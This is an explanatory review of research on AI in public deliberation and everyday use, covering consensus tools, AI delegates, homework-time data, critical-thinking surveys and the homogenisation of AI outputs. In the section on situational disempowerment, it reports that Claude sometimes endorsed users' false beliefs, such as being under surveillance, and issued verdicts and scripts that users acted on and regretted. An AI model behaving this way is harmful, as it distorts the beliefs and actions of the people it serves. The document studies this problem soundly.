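Wichers objects to the aim of the Habermas Machine more than to its performance. Its designers built it to produce agreement and counted convergence as success. In Wichers's view, they had therefore decided before anyone took part that democracy is for reaching consensus. The argument draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, conflict in ways that nobody can finally resolve. If Berlin is right, democracy has to keep the losing side in the debate so that it can challenge the decision later. Wichers also cites Henrik Skaug Sætra's concern that people may criticise a statement less if it comes from a machine that seems neutral.

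*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar objection from a scholar named Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself did not want deliberation steered towards consensus.

Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this. They say that a group statement can describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their remaining disagreement. "We agree about the flooding but not about the houses" would be useful to a council. The system can produce this statement only if the reward model predicts that it will beat a more agreeable one. A designer could change this by requiring every statement to set out the main disagreement, or by letting participants vote to record that they have no shared position.

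The objection is stronger when applied to how people form their views. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another. This spared them the social pressure of a meeting, and they often said they had learned about other viewpoints. But they did not have to answer an opponent's follow-up question or find out why a neighbour cared so much. People come to understand one another partly through such exchanges, which a faster route to an agreed text may leave out. The experiments did not test whether people could still explain the other side's case weeks later, which would measure any loss of understanding better than whether they liked the statement.

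Enríquez, Pei and Pentland propose four principles: AI should leave people free to reach their own conclusions, encourage respect between opponents, give everyone an equal chance to be heard, and support active citizenship without taking it over. They would use AI to make information easier to access, but not to speed up the work of understanding other people and reconsidering one's own view. They recommend that people check what AI writes, that AI offer several options instead of one, and that its help be optional.

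They also distinguish AI that finds agreement among things people have said from AI that writes a statement for people to agree on. They think the second kind may replace deliberation. Polis is an example of the first kind, and the Habermas Machine is an example of the second. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle whether a generated statement is acceptable. Residents might welcome a compromise about the edge of the wood that none of them had thought of, just as they might welcome one from a human mediator. They would need to see which opinions it drew on and have a real chance to reject it.

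Wichers might still think these principles put too much weight on harmony. Enríquez and colleagues want developers to judge systems partly by how well they build consensus, and they count it as a benefit that being asked by an AI to explain their reasons made people's positions less extreme, though a position can be both extreme and well considered. The bot that added missing arguments fits Wichers's view of democracy better because it gave participants more to disagree about.

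### Who would take part

People in the experiments had agreed to use AI, and many were paid, whereas a real consultation depends on volunteers. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, asked 1,850 German adults about tasks such as summarising arguments, checking facts and keeping discussion civil. The researchers described six tasks to each person, randomly presenting three as done by AI and three as done by humans. People were less willing to join a deliberation, and expected it to be of lower quality, when AI did the task. This "AI penalty" was larger among people who worried about AI's risks and smaller among those who saw benefits in it.

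The study measured intentions, and people might feel differently about a system they had tried. Still, if those most worried about AI stay away, organizers will hear less from them in a consultation on any subject, and a summary of the comments received cannot show who is missing. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that this divide would add to the usual one, in which people with little interest in politics do not take part.

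In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), 77.2% of respondents said that a personal AI report on how a community decision would affect their household would make them more likely to take part. This seems to conflict with the German experiment, but many people would presumably welcome such a report from anyone, whereas the experiment kept the task the same and changed only who did it. The two results are compatible if people like what AI can provide but would rather get it from a person. In the same survey, 49.7% chose an AI that helps them understand the issues and leaves the decision to them.

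### Organiser, adviser, delegate, decision-maker

| Role of the AI | What it does | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Groups, translates or summarises contributions | Give reasons, judge and decide | Polis in Taiwan |
| Adviser | Suggests wording, arguments or a shared statement | Accept, change or reject the suggestion | The rewording assistant, the Habermas Machine |
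| Delegate | Gives opinions and ranks options for someone who is absent | Brief it beforehand and correct it afterwards | Habermolt |
| Decision-maker | Chooses the outcome | Appeal, if the rules allow it | None of these trials |

These roles can overlap. An organiser that decides which comments a council reads has some of a decision-maker's power, even if councillors cast every vote.

AI delegates would save people the most time. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public platform where an AI agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views and joins deliberations while they are away. The agent writes an opinion, ranks the group's candidate statements and may add one of its own. Users can edit anything their agent does, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action most likely to misrepresent them.

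The agents did not reliably sound like their users. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each deliberation were to one another, with 1 meaning the closest possible match. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the pattern suggests that agents fill gaps in their notes with the model's usual answer, and a user who corrects one action a week would miss most of these substitutions.

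AI delegates may also agree with one another too readily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and gave each person's initial answer to a separate AI agent. In the comparisons that best matched how people and agents took part, the AI groups' rate of full consensus was at least 34 percentage points higher than the human groups' rate. Consensus among the agents did not indicate whether their answer was right.

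Public questions often have no right answer, so Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, used a measure from research on citizens' assemblies that tests whether people who weigh the considerations alike also rank the policies alike. Two people who disagree about a policy can still score well if their disagreement about what to do matches their disagreement about what matters. In 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents, the agents were as respectful as people and as good at giving reasons. But their scores on this measure improved only slightly, mostly on the less ethically contested topics, and their starting views were about a third as varied as those in human assemblies. Flechtner concludes that language models can support human reasoning on such questions but should not deliberate in people's place.

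If delegates are this unreliable, there is even less reason to let an AI decide, apart from the objections about authority. Enríquez and colleagues would keep language models away from formal decisions and use them in the informal discussion beforehand.

Several steps could stay free of AI without giving up most of its benefits. Participants could choose the questions, or at least add some. They could write down a first opinion before seeing any AI text, as participants in the Habermas Machine experiments did, which would reduce the influence of AI suggestions on what they think about. They could spend some time answering one another directly, in small groups if the consultation is large. People could also hear appeals against a moderator's decisions, cast the final vote and give the reasons for it. Those who need translation or help with writing would still need AI at some of these steps,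 so a complete ban would exclude people the technology was meant to include.

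## Records and surveys of everyday AI use

In most of the experiments and trials so far, people used AI because a researcher or organiser gave it to them. Companies' records show what people choose to do with AI, on a far larger scale, but seldom show why. Researchers can learn the reasons from surveys if people know them and are willing to share them.

### Less time on homework

*Faster Completion, Less Learning*, from May 2026, examines 3.2 million learning interactions between 2015 and 2025 on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. The records don't show whether a student used AI, so the researchers compared two kinds of problem. Word problems consist entirely of text, which a student can paste into a chatbot and have answered within seconds. Graph problems can't be pasted this way because the student has to read a plot and move parts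 of it on the screen. If students had started rushing all their homework, they would have spent less time on both kinds, whereas pasting problems into chatbots should have reduced the time mainly on word problems.

The calculation is a comparison of trends:

average log time on a topic = usual level for that topic + level for that quarter + β × quarters since ChatGPT's release (word problems only)

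The first term accounts for some topics being harder than others, and the second for anything that affected all problems in the same quarter. β is the rate at which time spent on word problems then diverged from time spent on graph problems. For college students it was −0.0284, or about 2.8% less time on word problems each quarter, relative to graph problems. Over eleven quarters, that multiplies the relative time by exp(11 × −0.0284), or about 0.73.

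| Students | Change in time on word problems relative to graph problems | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 5 (about age 10) | −1.3% | −8.8% to +6.7% |
| Middle school | −9.0% | −14.9% to −2.9% |
| High school | −31.3% | −37.3% to −25.4% |
| College | −26.9% | −34.2% to −19.0% |

Time on graph problems stayed stable. The age pattern also fits AI use, since older students do more of their work alone. Before ChatGPT, high school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems. Adjusting for that trend raises the estimated falls to about 37% and 36%, but this assumes the trend would have continued.

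An average can't show how many students were copying answers. Because the study averages the logarithm of time, the college result could arise if students finished 14% of word problems in a tenth of the usual time and spent the usual time on the rest, or if everyone took about a quarter less time, perhaps by asking for a hint when they got stuck. These would have very different effects on learning, so researchers would also need to test what students know.

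### Tests with and without supervision

More than 400 American colleges use a version of ALEKS to help decide which mathematics course a new student can take. Some students take the test under supervision and others without it. Across 12.2 million response times, unsupervised students became 11.6% faster on word problems relative to graph problems after ChatGPT's release. Supervised students showed no change, give or take about 3%.

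This is strong evidence that students used AI in the unsupervised tests. If they had become better at word problems, they would also have solved them faster under supervision. The evidence supports the same explanation for the homework records only indirectly, because nobody supervised the homework.

To find out whether students had learned less, the researchers needed questions that the software had not chosen to suit each student. About one in 30 questions on the placement test meets this condition. Over 22 quarters, supervised students had given only 6,698 answers to 66 such questions, an average of fewer than five answers per question per quarter. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem, relative to a graph problem, fell by 25% over eleven quarters. If students had previously got 60% of word problems right, that fall would bring them down to about 53%. But the 95% range for the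 fall in the odds is 2% to 44%, so the new figure could be anything from 46% to just under 60%.

As a further check, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels "word problem" and "graph problem" 1,000 times. An effect at least as large as the observed one appeared in 5.6% of the shuffles, and in 2.7% when they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty. The result is therefore much less certain than the fall in study time.

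On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. The researchers argue that only AI use readily explains why students did better on unsupervised tests but worse on supervised ones. However, the two changes could have different causes. Students who consult a chatbot during a test will get more answers right regardless of how much they have learned, so the rise is weak evidence about why supervised students did worse. Pandemic school closures, for example, may have left students weaker at reading, which would hurt them more on word problems than on graphs. The researchers found no decline before ChatGPT, but they had only nine full quarters of data from that period, and a slow decline might not show up in so little data.

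The study also could not follow anyone from a copied homework answer to a wrong test answer, because the homework and the placement tests came from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The finding on knowledge is credible largely because it agrees with randomised experiments such as the one in Turkey, where students who had practised with open access to GPT-4 did worse without it.

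### Situational disempowerment

Much of what people discuss with AI assistants has no right answer, unlike mathematics homework. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. They looked for situational disempowerment, in which a person holds inaccurate beliefs, makes inauthentic value judgements or acts in ways that are out of line with their values.

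The definition applies to what happens on a particular occasion, not to a person's general abilities. A resident who sends the council an AI-drafted comment that misstates their position counts as disempowered, even if they could have written an accurate one. Someone acting on their own values can also be disempowered, for example if they oppose a scheme because an assistant misinformed them about it.

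AI models classified the conversations to protect privacy. One version of Claude screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a stronger version rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". For value judgements, users in mild cases occasionally asked for Claude's opinion but kept the final say. In moderate cases they regularly asked Claude to decide what was right or wrong, and in severe cases they systematically left moral judgements to Claude.

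Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The rate for each of the other two kinds was between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 severe cases of the first kind each day.

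Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for around 40% of all use. The rate was about 5% for society and culture, the category closest to a citizen's concerns.

These rates depend on how well a model recognises rare cases. The classifier came within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. Small errors also matter more when the cases being counted are rare. If the classifier wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

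Where beliefs were at risk, Claude usually endorsed something the user already suspected and rarely invented a falsehood. In some severe cases, it treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof that the user was under surveillance. Where value judgements were at risk, users asked whether they had behaved badly or whether a partner was abusive, and usually accepted its verdict. Some asked it to judge public figures and institutions. Where actions were at risk, Claude often wrote complete messages for users to send to partners or relatives.

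In most of these cases, users asked for the verdict or the script, so a rule against hidden or steered influence would miss many of them. They look more like cognitive surrender, although a transcript can't show how much a user thought before accepting an answer.

### Potential and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows a person's values or what they did next. Suppose a resident asks Claude which side is right about the wood, gets a firm answer and thanks it. The resident may have let Claude's answer replace their own judgement, or Claude may have put into words what they had already decided.

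In moderate and severe cases, the researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of all conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). Some users had filed documents or ended relationships because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent messages Claude drafted and immediately regretted them, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

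The true figures are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant. The researchers found no signs of distorted value judgements in this sample, but that is weak evidence that there were none, because a person whose values have shifted may see nothing to regret, as Elster's account of sour grapes suggests.

User ratings can also fail to reveal harm. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Among conversations with signs of actual harm, ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false. Ratings were well below average when there were signs of distorted actions or value judgements, often including expressions of regret. A developer could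 therefore learn from ratings that people dislike sending messages that don't sound like them, but not that an assistant has misled them.

Users rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious answer, so these ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered.

### A rising trend with several possible causes

The rated conversations also covered a longer period, from late 2024 to late 2025. Among more than 500,000 of them, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Signs of actual harm increased that summer and fell towards the end of the period.

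Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, so the new models may have behaved differently. But the rate rose over several months, and a change in the model alone would probably have had a more sudden effect. People also began to discuss risky subjects more often, but this can't fully explain the increase because the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude as they got used to it.

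The trend could also appear without any change in how often such conversations happen, because people choose which ones to rate. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 50 are potentially disempowering and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the 50 conversations rise from 5% to about 7% of those rated. Sharma and colleagues think several of these causes probably operated together, and their data cannot separate them.

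### How workers describe their own thinking

Researchers can use surveys to ask about thinking that records of AI use don't show. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. The participants described 936 tasks they had done with AI and said they had thought critically for about 60% of them.

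In their examples, both users knew enough to see what a good result required. A teacher who wanted a picture about handwashing noticed that the AI had left out the soap dispensers and asked again. A nurse checked a leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines.

People's confidence was closely related to whether they reported thinking critically, but the direction depended on what they were confident in. Each extra point of confidence in the AI's ability to do the task, on a five-point scale, went with half the odds of reporting critical thinking. A 60% chance, for example, would fall to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task went with about 30% higher odds, and each extra point of confidence in their ability to evaluate the AI's answer went with about 36% higher odds. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker,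 2026) reasonably concludes that confidence is neither good nor bad in general.

People may trust AI most on tasks that need little thought, so a link between trust and less critical thinking doesn't necessarily mean that trusting AI makes people think less. One participant who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound more professional said that it was a simple task and critical thinking "didn't feel relevant". The analysis accounted for the broad type of task but not its difficulty or importance.

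Most participants also said that AI reduced the effort of thinking. They reported less effort in 79% of the tasks that involved understanding and organising ideas, and in 55% of those that involved evaluating them. Lee and colleagues suggest that people who report less effort might be doing the same thinking with better support, leaving some of it to the AI, or thinking less. They might also mistake a reduction in work for a reduction in thinking. Many participants said they spent less time finding information and more time checking it.

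Many people said they checked AI answers to avoid bad consequences. One pharmacist, for example, feared suspension if her professional records contained mistakes. This reason applies less to politics, because voters face no such penalty. The obstacles to checking apply to politics more readily. Participants said they lacked time or the knowledge needed to judge an answer. A salesperson with a daily quota said they "don't have much room to ponder over the result", and a resident with a deadline tonight could be in the same position.

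### A correlation that needs caution

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, claims that frequent AI use goes with weaker critical thinking skills because people offload more of their thinking. The study surveyed 666 people in the UK, recruited through social media. Nearly half had doctorates, so they were far from typical.

The survey's main weakness is that all eight items on critical thinking rely on people's descriptions of themselves, such as how often they compare sources or how confident they are that they can recognise fake news. The paper refers to an established test of critical thinking, but its published questionnaire contains no problems to solve. A careful person who knows how easy it is to be fooled might report less confidence than a careless one. The questions on AI use are also broad and count recommendation algorithms as AI tools, so the results are weak evidence about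 chatbots in particular.

The reported statistics are inconsistent too. One table gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.49, and the next gives −0.68. The first would mean that differences in AI use account for about a quarter of the variation in critical thinking scores, and the second for nearly half. *Correction* (Gerlich, 2025) replaced a table that had duplicated another and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. But the new table's figures for the effect of education on "deep thinking activities" are the same as the old table's figures for its effect on critical thinking, although the two are supposed to be different measures.

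Even with sound figures, a survey taken at one time could not show whether AI use or weaker critical thinking came first. People who dislike weighing sources may turn to AI more often, and age or education may affect both habits. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (December 2025), by contrast, people who scored higher on a new scale of critical thinking about AI used AI more often and were better at checking facts. That scale covers how people treat AI answers, so someone could score well on it and still reason less often without AI. This finding is also a correlation, but it makes it hard to defend a simple rule that more use means less thought.

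### Fears and wishes for limits

Gerlich also interviewed 50 of the participants, and people in every age group said they worried about losing mental skills. One said, "I feel like I'm losing my ability to think critically." The interviews are better evidence that people have this fear than that it is justified. They also can't show how common the fear is, because people who volunteer for a study of AI and thinking may worry about it more than most.

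Polls of the wider public suggest some support for limits on AI. In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, most US adults thought AI was developing too fast, but people can think so because they worry about jobs, crime or electricity bills rather than their own reasoning. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, about half the respondents preferred an AI that leaves the decision to people. That is closer to a wish to protect one's own judgement, though it concerns the role people want AI to have, not what they would forbid.

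A poll on this subject would need to ask several questions separately. A parent might support a ban on chatbots in primary schools and want companies to disclose how they train chatbots, but object to any limit on using one at work. Someone who fears becoming dependent on AI may want a tool that helps them use it less, but not want any law.

### Why people's answers differ from the records

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* cites two surveys of school students in which self-reported cheating was about as common after ChatGPT's release as before it. The paper's own records show high school students spending 31.3% less time on word problems relative to graph problems. Both results can be true because they measure different things. A student who pastes a practice problem into a chatbot may not consider it cheating, because nobody is marking the work, and can truthfully tell a survey that they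 haven't cheated. The cheating rate would also stay the same if students who used to copy from friends now copy from ChatGPT.

Some people also give false answers about their AI use. The paper describes another study that looked for heavy AI use among 70 undergraduates by examining their behaviour and the content of their work. About a fifth seemed to have relied on chatbots for every written assignment in a philosophy course. More than half of the students with clear signs of AI use denied it. The method may have wrongly identified a few of them, but embarrassment and fear of punishment give students good reason to deny using AI.

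Others may be sincere but mistaken. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) argues that AI immediately improves people's work, and that they then judge their own ability by the improved work. They would then report high confidence, which would be a particular problem for surveys like those of Lee and Gerlich that rely on people's own accounts of how well or how often they think. People could also underestimate how much they depend on AI, since they would find out only when they had to work without it.

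Records capture behaviour but not the thinking behind it. Lee and colleagues note that someone who uses an AI's answer without changing a word may have considered it carefully and found nothing to change. On ALEKS, a student who finishes a problem quickly may have copied the answer or understood the problem. The Claude study examined each conversation separately, so it could not show whether users who accepted a verdict later changed their minds.

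Researchers could reduce these problems by collecting both kinds of evidence from the same people. With their consent, a study could keep records of how a group used AI over a year, ask them every few months how much they relied on it, and test them without it at the start and the end. Researchers could then see whether the people who said they checked answers did so, and whether those who stopped checking lost the ability.

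## Measurements of diversity in argument and belief

Researchers who followed the same people for a year could learn whether each person still reasoned well alone, but could miss a loss of variety across the group. Discussions of homogenisation often conflate three claims: that AI outputs resemble one another, that people's AI-assisted writing becomes more alike, and that people's own beliefs converge. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others, because people can rewrite or discard an assistant's output, and people who submit similar comments may still disagree.

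### Counting different reasons

Measuring diversity requires deciding which differences matter. Rios-Sialer (2026) points out in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that texts can use a wide vocabulary and still convey essentially the same meaning, so diversity is meaningful only in relation to a stated context. In a planning consultation, the most useful measure is the number of different reasons people give.

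One suitable measure, Hill–Shannon diversity, comes from ecologists, who use it to describe how varied the species in a sample are:

diversity = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of comments that give a particular reason, and the sum covers all the reasons. The result equals the number of reasons if all are equally common, and is lower if a few dominate.

If ten residents write alone and give five reasons, two residents to each, the diversity is 5. If they all use the same assistant, and eight write about traffic, one about bats and one about flooding, the sum is 0.8 × 0.22 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.30, or about 0.64, and the diversity is exp(0.64), or about 1.9. Every comment may be clearer than the one it replaced and cite the right policy, but the council hears fewer reasons and mostly hears one. If the assistant also helps two residents who would have stayed silent, and each adds a different new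 reason, the diversity rises to 3.

### Similarity between AI outputs

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, taken from about 26,000 that people had sent to chatbots. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the answers were, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, although both belonged to the Qwen family.

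These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request normally are. Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, looked instead at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Half of these pairs scored above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8 even under a setting meant to increase variety. So the models' answers do converge, but by less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

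Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of answers, about rivers and weavers. In the answers from 43 of their models, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. However, time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects Schaeffer and colleagues tried. People have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and neither team had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

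Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, avoided the problem of similarity scores by asking for single words, which either match or don't. When 105 models were asked to name a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak". For 20 categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with the first answers psychologists had recorded from people. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the people's. The comparison is rough because the people were American students in about 2004 and were listing as many examples as they could. When naming a country, the people were more uniform than the models, as two-thirds of them named the United States and the models hardly ever did.

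When models avoid the most common answer, they tend to choose the same alternative. In response to a request to name a condiment, for example, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard. A resident who asks three assistants for ideas may therefore get little more variety than they would from one, just as several AI advisers with correlated errors add little to a vote.

### Where the sameness begins

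Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that models' answers were already very similar when developers had only tuned them on examples of good answers. Later training on preferences, in which raters may favor familiar answers, made the answers slightly more similar.

To look earlier in training, the researchers tuned a small model that had only learned to predict text. The tuning data included 30 examples of metaphors, none about the five subjects they planned to test. The model still came to favour one comparison for four of the five subjects. When they added one example of the comparison the model already favoured for a subject, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of answers. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect, but adding five to seven copies did.

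Fortier and colleagues conclude that models acquire these preferences in the first stage of training, and that later stages reveal and amplify them. Parikh found some support for this. In models that had only learned to predict text, the most common answer across the 105 models already ranked first among the leading candidates in 56% to 68% of categories. However, one such model never chose "serendipity" when asked to pick a word, but chose it 14% of the time after tuning on examples. Two DeepSeek models built from the same base also differ widely in how often they give the usual answer. Developers can therefore affect how uniform the answers are, but changing how they use approval ratings is unlikely to remove the uniformity.

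### Variety in factual claims

A lack of information matters more to a democracy than a lack of original metaphors. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured epistemic diversity, which they define as the variety of claims about the world in a set of AI outputs. They gave 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 200 differently worded requests on each of 155 topics. They divided the answers into 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning and calculated the Hill–Shannon diversity of the groups.

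The models' claims generally became more varied over time, except in the Qwen family, but every model produced less varied claims than the top 40 pages of a Google search. The search scored 3,110 on average, and GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621. Letting models consult web pages before answering made their claims more varied, and smaller models gave more varied claims than larger ones. On country-specific topics, the claims matched English Wikipedia better than the local-language version in five of the eight countries tested.

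This measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so a higher score isn't always better. Few people read 40 web pages, so a resident who would have opened only the first result may come across more claims by asking an assistant. The loss of variety is clearer for a whole town, whose residents might otherwise have read different pages and compared what they found.

### Arguments in public debate

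In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied writing closer to what a council receives. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 *New York Times* debates and 448 longer ones from 61 *Boston Review* forums. Five AI models then wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. Another model extracted each essay's main and supporting arguments and marked which ones substantially overlapped. For main arguments, its labels matched those of each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

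An argument counts as unique if it overlaps with no other argument from the same group in the same debate. Larger groups have more chances to overlap, so the researchers calculated what would happen in samples of equal size:

chance that an argument is unique in a sample = C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1)

Here n is the number of arguments in the group, d is the number of other arguments that overlap with the one being scored, m is the sample size, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If nine people write and two make the same argument, each of those two has a 35/70, or 50%, chance of being unique in a sample of five. The group's score is the average of these chances.

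| Share of arguments that were unique | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Supporting arguments, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Supporting arguments, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

The figures for supporting arguments compare essays that share a main argument. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models said people should maintain essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. The others raised points such as the religious meaning of purification and the futility of trying to control suburban life. People also supported their arguments with more specific cases, while the models more often used general principles and hedged.

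The human writers were a demanding comparison because both publications invited their contributors, and editors have good reason to choose people who will disagree. Ordinary residents commenting on a wood would probably repeat one another more. Kim and colleagues also measured variety, not quality, so some of the unique arguments may have been poor.

Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including two preference models, and all tended to score essays with common arguments higher than essays with unique ones. A developer who uses such scores in training may therefore be rewarding arguments that other essays already make.

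### Writing with AI help

*Argument Collapse* tested essays that models wrote alone, so it cannot show how much variety remains when a person chooses the argument and edits the text. Experiments on people writing with AI have also found a loss of variety, though mostly in nonpolitical writing. According to Parikh, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that writers helped by GPT-4 produced stories that were better but more alike. Parikh also cites Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), who found that people who brainstormed with AI came up with more similar ideas without noticing. These results are consistent with evidence that an assistant's suggestions affect which topics a writer takes up.

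Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, offer a mathematical account of how this could happen to style. In one version, a writer's style settles at:

(1 − λ) × the writer's preferred style + λ × the assistant's style

Suppose one resident prefers to use "I" in 60% of sentences, another prefers 20%, and the assistant uses it in 30%. If λ is 0.5 for both, they end up at 45% and 25%, and the gap between them halves.

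Writers may choose a high λ because readers reward clear, conventional prose. They don't consider the value of their distinctive style to others, so they can conform more than is best for the group. In this model, personal assistants that learn from each writer can preserve differences in style. Thejaswi and colleagues tested the model only in simulations, and it covers style, which matters less to a council than content, since 20 comments written in the same polite prose could still report 20 different problems.

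### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might narrow people's beliefs. Models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and then learn again from the users they have influenced. Each repetition can make people more confident even if nobody has discovered anything new. Eventually one belief, possibly a false one, could become so dominant that contrary evidence barely affects it.

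Their formal model can be applied to 100 residents who want to know how many days a year the footpath floods:

1. Each resident makes an observation, with some error, and tells the AI what they now believe.
2. The AI combines these beliefs and tells everyone the result.
3. Residents treat the result as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the AI. They therefore count some of their own observations twice.
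4. The AI learns their more confident beliefs and counts the same observations again.

The outcome depends on a single number:

G = number of people × weight the AI gives each person × weight each person gives the AI

A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. G is the factor by which confidence grows each time a belief passes from people to the AI and back. If G is 1 or less, everyone's own observations eventually lead them to the truth. If G is greater than 1, confidence compounds while new observations accumulate at a steady rate. Errors in the earliest observations then have a lasting effect, and the group becomes certain of a wrong answer.

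With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 push G past 1. But this assumes the weight the AI gives each person stays the same however many people there are. If the AI instead averaged their beliefs, giving each a weight of 0.01, G would exceed 1 only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person tends to fall as a group grows, and that fact-checking and knowledge from other sources also work against lock-in.

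They also simulated 100 people with a language model and had them repeatedly consult an AI authority that summarised their views. The simulated people converged near one extreme on all four topics tested. This is weak evidence about real people, because groups of AI agents agree much more readily than human groups do, as Shao found with a logic puzzle.

### A test on real conversations

Qiu and colleagues then analysed WildChat, a collection of conversations that about 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects at the top and specific concepts at the ends of the branches. Concepts on nearby branches count as similar. The diversity score runs from 0, if all the concepts are identical, to 1, if they are unrelated. The main analysis covered only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

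If the hypothesis is right, variety should start to fall faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes that could be studied. Another analysis covered the most active 1% of users and adjusted for differences such as language and time. Variety was lower after updates on all six measures, but chance could explain four of those results. Over the whole period, the main measure fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.

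Other changes at the same dates, such as people using a new version for different tasks, might explain some of the drop. The records also don't show what the new versions had learned from users, which is essential to the proposed loop. Messages are also an indirect guide to beliefs, since a resident who asks only about bats for a month may not have changed their mind about housing. Qiu and colleagues call the results early-stage evidence.

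### Whether people's views converge

Two experiments measured people's views or choices directly. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) had 4,088 Americans rate policy proposals before and after discussing either the proposals or travel with one of six AI models. It compared the results with those of earlier deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced material, discussed it in small groups and questioned experts.

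On average, the AI conversations moved opinion on the proposals in similar directions to the deliberative polls. But people's views became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, with the standard deviation rising by about 0.1 points on a 10-point scale, whereas it fell by 0.13 points in the polls. The rise was not clearly different from the change among people who discussed travel, so the experiment does not show that AI makes people's views diverge. It also found no sign that views converge, at least after one conversation of about ten minutes.

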